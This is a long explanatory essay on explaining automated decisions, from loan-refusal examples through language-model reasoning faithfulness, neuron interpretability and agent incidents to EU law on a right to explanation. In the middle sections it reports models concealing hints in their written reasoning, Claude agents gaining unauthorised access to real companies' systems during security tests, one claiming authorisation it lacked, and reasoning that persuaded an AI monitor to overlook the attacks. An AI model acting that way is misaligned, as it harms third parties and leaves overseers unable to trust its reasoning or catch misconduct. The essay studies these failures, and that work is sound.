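The last kind of evidence lies outside the model's inputs. Suppose the applicant has another $20,000 at a different bank, which is not in the model's data. Refusing her may be the best decision given her age, income and current account, but the wrong one given her savings as well. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that more information does not increase the average number of wrong decisions an ideal model makes.

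This holds for the number of wrong decisions only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.9, and 200 applicants each have a 92% chance. It approves them all, and 16 default. New evidence then divides them into 100 people at 89% and 100 at 95%. The bank now refuses the first group, of whom 89 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 5 default, so it makes 94 wrong decisions. The bank is still better off, because a threshold of 0.9 implies that it considers a default nine times as bad as losing a good customer. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims without always serving the applicants.

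Evidence the model overlooked is also the hardest to use. The bank has no model that includes savings held elsewhere, so the applicant has to persuade a person that her savings matter enough to change the decision. Whether she succeeds depends on that person's judgment and authority, which no description of the model can supply.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant's counterfactual could meet this standard, because a lender that refuses a small loan but would grant a slightly larger one has probably made a mistake that a reviewer can find.

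Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If a bank would have approved an applicant had she been born in the country, she can object without showing that she would have repaid. The counterfactual supports her complaint directly, because she objects to the bank using her birthplace at all. Behm, by contrast, still had to show that his illness had lowered his test result and did not affect his work, even if a better result would have got him an interview.

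Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and a bank has little reason to send one that reveals discrimination. The counterfactuals that help applicants get a different decision are about things they can change, but discrimination mostly involves characteristics they cannot change, such as race. Even a separate counterfactual for each of those characteristics may not reveal it. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

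Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants query the model themselves a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. The 32-year-old could test a balance of $15,000 on the second bank's model and learn that it would still reject her, which was not in the bank's letter. This result should trigger a review of the model, although it would not show that the bank was wrong to refuse her at $4,000.

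Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find wrong data. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to give a ratio that she already met. She would see the mistake at once if the bank showed her the file.

Questions are more useful for finding overlooked evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man, Yaojun, because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The counterfactual alerts him to a medical fact he might never have thought to mention. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be right even though the model's pattern does not fit him.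 A layperson could easily miss this, which strengthens the case for expert help.

Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts, partly because an expert who sees many cases can notice patterns that no single applicant could. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), 14 specialists in AI regulation and design likewise distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and challenges in court from those made elsewhere.

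### What this would cost

Banks would have to train extra models, open their files, answer queries and read whatever applicants send them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions is nearly worthless without such evidence, and that an institution unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The costs also vary. Training 100 models on three columns of loan records takes a computer little time, and sending an applicant the three figures the bank used costs almost nothing. Case workers are expensive, but a bank can reserve them for refusals where the models disagree or the applicant provides new evidence.

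Gaming is a more serious worry about queries. People who learn how a model works can change their details without becoming safer borrowers, for instance by borrowing $10,000 from their parents for a week. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually best placed to do this. Vredenburgh suggests explaining what actually causes people to repay, so that applicants improve their finances and not merely their scores. That works for advice about the future, but someone contesting a past decision needs to know what the bank did with her details. The evidence most useful to her is of little use for gaming. She can't learn how to exploit the model by seeing her recorded income, though she could learn which number to fake from the standard letter, which recommends a balance of $14,000.

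Unlimited queries would also allow a competitor to reconstruct the model, and might reveal information about the people in its training data. Limiting the number of queries reduces both risks but makes applicants more likely to miss the question that matters. A case worker who knows where such models tend to fail can make better use of a small number of queries.

One could still object that Freiesleben and colleagues undervalue ordinary explanations. An explanation can be a useful clue without proving anything, and they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point. If an applicant refused by their German tree learned that it would have approved her had she asked for more money, she would have good reason to demand its test results. The tree judged 68% of test applicants correctly, whereas approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. Its error rates imply that 37 of the 70 test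 applicants it refused were good risks. Those figures are a much better argument for reconsidering her refusal than the counterfactual is, but she might never have asked for them without it.

### What contestation requires of an explanation

If people are to contest decisions, "explainable" has to cover more than the model. An applicant needs to know which details the bank used and where it got them, what standard it applied and why, and how often equally good models would have decided differently. She also needs a way to test whether corrected details would change the decision, and someone with the power to reverse it has to consider evidence that the model left out. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, European data protection law arguably gives people rights to much of this already, though whether they need it is a separate question.

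An auditor can show that a system fails this standard by planting known errors in the files of volunteer applicants and counting how many of them find the error and get the refusal reversed. Both banks would do badly on this test. The first bank's advice to save $14,000 is sound and will get the applicant her loan, but its letter gives her no way to discover that a clerk left a zero off her income.

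## What can explainability mean for large language models and agents?

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Suppose a bank uses one to read each application and recommend a decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal can ask the model why it recommended refusal, and it will produce a clear, polite paragraph within seconds. But it could have written an equally good paragraph in favour of approval, so the quality of the writing is no evidence that the reasons given produced the recommendation.

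People use "explanation" for three different things here.

| Account | Where it comes from | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model writes them when someone asks about an output | The model computed the output in another way |
| Written reasoning | The model writes it before giving its answer | Something changed the answer but does not appear in the text, or deleting steps from the text makes no difference |
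| Internal account | Researchers work it out from the activity inside the network | Switching off the parts it names does not have the predicted effect |

### The reasons a model gives when asked

Researchers at Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, try to find out how a model computes something by first identifying its features. These are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then describe the circuits through which these features interact to produce an output. They can test a circuit by suppressing one of its features and checking whether the output changes as expected.

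Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

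The school method is a good justification for the answer, and a pupil could use it to check the sum, but it is a false account of how the model got the answer. The model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of carrying the 1, none of which describe the model's own pathways. A developer who used the model's description to predict its mistakes would look for errors in carrying, even though the model did not carry.

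Stated reasons are not always invented. In October 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. A later paper from the company, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), found that Claude can report on a small, privileged set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing runs automatically. A stated reason might therefore be accurate if it concerns something in that set. But an applicant who reads "your balance was too low" cannot tell which part of the processing the sentence describes, if any.

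### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The technique became popular because it made answers more accurate. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) points out that the research behind it focused mainly on performance, not on whether the text faithfully described how the model reached its answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question, and on one set of tasks their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models gave other reasons for the wrong answer and did not mention the pattern.

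Those models are now old, and developers have since trained "reasoning models", which learn by trial and error to write long chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. They also found evidence that reward models, which developers commonly use to train models to give responses people prefer, make the responses less faithful. If so, training with reward models has much the same effect as a bank choosing its letters by how customers react.

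Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported less encouraging results. It compared models' answers to each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made the models switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes documented cases of reasoning models writing "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one.

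A bank could run the same test by adding a manager's note, "probably one to refuse", to 1,000 copies of old applications. Suppose the note changed 200 recommendations to refusals, and the model's reasoning mentioned it in 50 of those cases, or 25%. In the other 150, a loan officer would read an argument about balances and debts without learning that the note had changed the recommendation.

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 59% and 39%, show how much the result depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chua and Evans used only one set of questions and one type of hint, in which the prompt suggests that somebody favours an answer. It also cites evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A single percentage advertised by a developer is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in a bank.

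Researchers also dispute what an omission proves. The full title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes the claim that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is true in general, because no text of a few hundred words could list everything that happens in a large network, and an incomplete account can be true in what it does say. But the hint in these experiments is a major omission, because the model would have given another answer without it. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know about the manager's note more than anything else in the file. If the model denies that there was a hint, its account is false as well as incomplete.

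Other tests examine whether the model uses its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a crucial step, that step probably did not produce it. A more radical remedy is to have the model translate a problem into formal symbols and let a conventional program solve it. The text is then the program's actual input, much as a readable scorecard is the model itself and not a description of it. *Lie to Me* objects that this works only for structured problems. A question such as whether an applicant's account of her business is plausible cannot be translated this way.

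Which text the reader sees also matters. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which the reasoning before the answer appeared more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence in open-weight models. A bank that sends applicants only the final answer may be withholding the more faithful explanation.

### Reasoning text as a warning system

Developers want to read a model's reasoning mainly to catch misbehaviour. For that, the text only needs to reveal the relevant facts, even if it misdescribes much of the computation. *Lie to Me* calls this property monitorability and cites evidence that it varies sharply between model families. In a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR made the related point that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but when a task is too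 hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, those steps must appear in the text.

That reassurance holds only while models need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers of more capable models may therefore have less reasoning to read, even if everything the models write is true.

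### Reading individual neurons

Researchers who do not want to depend on what a model writes can examine its neurons, small units that each compute one number from the numbers they receive. For years most of them thought this was hopeless. One well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual theory was that a network puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron when it runs out of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that instead. As with any imitation, an account that is true of the second network may be false of the original model.

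Several papers from 2026 challenge the need for a stand-in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the separated concepts do, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata makes a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

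Cammarata thinks that most neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs developed the newer ones from an old one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, so an analyst who more readily counts related jobs as one will get a higher number.

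In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

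A description of a neuron can also be tested and found wrong, so it is more than a label. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. Using only a neuron's description, the judge distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

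### How much of a model's behaviour these accounts cover

These percentages count neurons or sampled cases, so they don't measure how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. Researchers who know what 90% of the parts do may still be unable to explain 90% of the outputs, because each output depends on many parts at once. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and an output depends on 100 neurons, chosen independently, there is about a 5% chance that researchers understand all 100.

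The real number is probably well above 100. For each token, Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of the neurons they examined and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but that still left 320 neurons in every layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many. So larger models may take longer to explain even if they use a smaller share of their neurons.

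*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, which is the closest available estimate of how much model behaviour can be explained. Even in those cases, they had explained only a fraction of what the model was doing. The work dates from March 2025 and used an older model and short prompts, and the neuron research may have improved on this result since. But on this evidence, a bank could not promise every applicant it refuses an explanation based on the model's internal workings.

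Partial explanations are still useful when the question is narrow. An auditor who suspects that a model treats foreign-born applicants differently only needs to know whether some neurons both respond to birthplace and push the model towards "refuse", not what every neuron behind a refusal does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that purpose, so a readable component is not necessarily the best tool.

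### Should oversight depend on internal accounts?

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for relying on this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal a model's dangerous tendencies before release. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He also argued that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and might deserve rights.

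According to course materials from the MIT student group MAIA, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks it will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several defences, not the central one. This caution is reasonable because a method that reveals only part of a model's computation can show that something harmful is there but cannot rule out something harmful in the rest.

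Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were even more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody can compress a terabyte of numbers into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study a model from the top down, through patterns spread across the whole network.

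Since then, both research teams have moved towards more modest aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, Amodei's company. Its team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of its models, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

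The neuron research is more encouraging, and Cammarata says the outlook is far better than it once seemed. The research counts strongly against the view that the parts of a network are illegible. It weakens the compression argument less, because a network can be readable part by part and still be too large for anyone to follow, like Erasmus and colleagues' mechanism with a million parts. For now, the compression argument seems to be a sound objection to the possibility of explaining a large model completely, but a weak one to the possibility of answering one well-chosen question about it.

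### Explaining what an agent did

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Explaining an agent's behaviour therefore means explaining a course of action, which may run to thousands of steps. The most detailed attempt so far concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

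Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. The evidence was that the models repeatedly called the internet simulated in their written reasoning. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew the claim and conceded that it should not have made it "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

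Anthropic used four methods for the second account. The table gives a result from each method for the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | It treated new evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of steps and clearly as real in 1% | Models do not write down everything that affects their actions |
| Stopping the record at some point and asking the model about its situation | 13% of answers acknowledged possible real harm, but 27% did when the question promised privacy | Answers depend on the wording |
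| Translating internal activity into words | In 44 of 234 steps that called the environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that it was real | The translation tool can make things up |
| Changing the evidence and running the model again | At one point, signs of a real system raised mentions of that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of unauthorised action stayed at about 45% | The reconstruction may differ from the original conditions |

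The last row is the most informative because it shows how the July explanation fares on Woodward's interventionist test. If the model acted because it took the systems for simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it stop. That evidence mostly changed what the model wrote rather than what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of the runs.

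Anthropic also found a cause that reading the model's reasoning would probably not have revealed. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of the runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if three of the model's own steps followed it. Having started on a course of action seems to have made the model more likely to continue, even though that is not a sensible reason to do so.

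The same tests gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. With further evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended on whether the attack appeared to be authorised rather than whether the target appeared to be real.

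Questioning Opus 4.7 would have been a poor substitute. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who exactly had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. The second question strongly hints at the answer, so the admission is no better than the earlier claim as evidence of what had driven the attack.

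Written reasoning can still affect what a model does, as it did in the incident involving an unreleased research model, even though that model's earlier reading of the evidence had been biased. Anthropic re-ran the record from the point where the model had recognised a real company and backed off. The model backed off again within ten steps in only 5.5% of the runs. It did so in every run when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

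Anthropic writes that it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This seems a weak reason, since relying on the same text produced the July account. Re-running the model at least tests an explanation against a result that could refute it. This test requires a complete record of the run, and someone other than the developer should be able to repeat it. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 record publicly and given METR access for an independent investigation.

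The assessment also describes a case in which a model's reasoning worked as rhetoric on an AI monitor. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records for dangerous conduct, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's steps, because the reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated and so permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning everywhere would not be a solution, however. The monitor caught the research model's incident, but probably only because that model had put the harm into words.

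## What does the law require when it demands an explanation?

Anthropic could correct its first account of the incidents because it had the records and could rerun the models. A refused loan applicant has no such access, so what she learns depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her. A legal duty must also specify who owes an explanation to whom, what counts as failing to give one, and what the consequences are, all of which an ethics code can leave open.

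### A right that the articles do not name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

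Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. But recitals help courts interpret the articles and do not create duties by themselves.

This left room for two readings. On the narrow reading, a bank could send every applicant the same page about how it uses age, income and balance, because lawmakers had considered a right to explanation and kept it out of the binding text. On the broad reading, people were entitled to the reasons for a decision, because the right to contest it would be of little use without them. Shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, judged that the broad reading had become the better supported one. It cited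 an opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), who took Article 15 to cover both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

### When a score is already a decision

Pikamäe wrote that opinion in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans and passes them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender alone made the decision.

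If the credit agency SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, OQ could not have required an explanation of the score from either company. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

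The ruling protects an applicant less if her bank runs its own model and has a loan officer confirm the results. If the officer has real influence, the decision is not solely automated, and the bank can argue that Article 15 does not oblige it to explain the model's logic. A bank could weaken an applicant's right by adding an officer who rarely disagrees with the model. Courts can disregard such token involvement. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. But an applicant would have to show how the officer reviews the results, which is hard for her to find out.

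### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when a mobile phone operator refused CK, a woman in Austria, a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

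On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, which had given CK a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. This did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. CK then asked the Vienna authorities to enforce the ruling. They refused, saying that the company had met its obligation, although it had disclosed nothing further since the ruling.

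CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company owed her. The expert's minimum had four parts:

- the personal data that the company had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

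The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. These would let her check whether the rest was accurate.

CK had good reason to check the company's explanation, which indicated very good credit standing even though the actual profiling had classified her as unable to pay €10 a month. It seemed to describe a different assessment from the one that had lost her the contract. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful" and whether CK had to be able to verify it.

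### What the court required

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The court started with the wording, which varies between the EU's languages. The word describing the information means "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, while the German and English words suggest that the information is both understandable and of some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then turned to Article 12, which requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

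The court gave the most weight to the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court therefore defined the company's duty as explaining "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A company does not comply by sending a clear, plausible account of a calculation it did not perform. The court applied this to CK's case. If the company had never given her the profile it supplied to the phone operator, she could obtain it under her right of access. If the actual profile differed from the result of the "equal weighting" the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

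Sending the algorithm would not meet the duty, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent the applicant a printout of every branch its model used would therefore still owe her an explanation, even though Erasmus and colleagues would count the printout as one. The court also held that the complexity of the operations does not release a company from its duty.

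The judgment gives only one indication of what might be a sufficient explanation. For a credit profile, a national court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which can mislead people about other cases, as it did in John-Mathews's experiment. Much depends on how national courts read "the extent to which". The second bank's letter gives one variation that would have changed the result, a balance of $14,000. An applicant could argue that the letter is incomplete because the extent also includes the refusal at $15,000.

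### Trade secrets and checking

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

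This procedure stops companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret. It also gives the model's details to someone who can compare them with the explanation. An authority with this access could run the same kinds of tests that researchers use on explanation methods.

The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if CK can determine that it is accurate. The CJEU replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check the personal data on file, which would reveal a clerk's typing error. It required a true explanation but did not adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to verify the explanation without help. If she doubts what the company tells her, she has to complain or sue.

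Authorities can fine a company that violates these rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation. But CK's case moved slowly. More than five years after a court had ruled in her favour, she had a clearer statement of her right, and the case went back to Vienna for the court there to decide what the company still had to tell her. The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš titled a paper "a procedural sedative", and the phrase would suit a right that calmed people with the promise of an explanation and then took this long to deliver one, though not the ruling itself, in which the court told a company that its explanation could be false and that falsity would count against it.

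### A new duty for lenders

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers a more specific right. It applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The word "solely" is missing, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer confirm the model's result. The consumer can request three things from the lender:

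- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- an opportunity to express her own view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If the lender used automated processing, it must also say so and tell her about her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. An applicant who has never heard of the GDPR would therefore learn of her rights from the refusal.

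Article 18 also regulates the assessment itself, which the GDPR's right to explanation does not. Lenders must base it on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, verify that information appropriately, and leave out sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin. They may not use social networks as an external source. A bank that judged applicants by age, income and balance alone would struggle to comply, however well it explained its decisions, because it would be ignoring their expenses. An applicant can therefore argue that a refusal was unlawful, not merely badly explained. In Krishnan's terms, the bank must provide part of a justification as well as a cause.

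The directive does not specify when a review must change the outcome. A lender could comply by rereading the file and confirming the refusal. The directive also does not entitle anyone to a loan, and lenders may only lend if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. It does require lenders to document their procedures and keep the information they used, so a reviewer or an authority would at least have a record to examine.

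According to the text published by the Council of the EU, member states must provide out-of-court dispute resolution and give an authority the power to investigate. Consumers cannot waive their rights. The states set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The directive sets no amount for a bad explanation, so the penalty a bank risks will vary from country to country.

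In some countries it may currently risk nothing under this directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for adopting national laws and 20 November 2026 as the date they take effect. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave 16 states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to transpose the directive before it might take them to court. Spain then also missed the November 2026 date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Austria has a new consumer credit act that transposes the directive, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Handelsverband, the country's retail association.

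The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their government has passed a law to implement it. An applicant in Vienna can now ask her bank for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision, while an applicant in Madrid may have to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated.

### The AI Act's two kinds of explanation

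The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Two articles deal with explanation, and they are addressed to different parties.

Article 13 requires the company that builds a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known limits and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for explaining its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system that cannot explain its output at all. It is easy to tell when a provider has failed to supply these instructions, and the provider can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide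 turnover. It is much harder to tell when a system is not transparent enough, because the article sets no test of whether, for example, a loan officer has interpreted an output correctly. An inspector with limited time will find it easier to check that the instructions contain every required heading.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III when they are subject to a decision based on the system's output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that a human made based on the output.

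The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement by reporting that its model produced a score, that a loan officer relied on it, and that a low balance counted against the applicant, without describing how the model treats balances. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, holds that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. That would be consistent with the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR, but Article 86 itself does not state it.

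Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already grants the right. Since the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means and the Consumer Credit Directive covers automated assessments of borrowers, Article 86 will probably add little for someone refused an ordinary consumer loan. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a model's ranking. Her claim under the GDPR is weak because a person made the decision, and hiring has no equivalent of the credit directive.

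### Did Article 86 move?

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which the regulation postponed the high-risk duties. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, except for one paragraph about guidelines. The delay covers Article 13, which is in Section 2.

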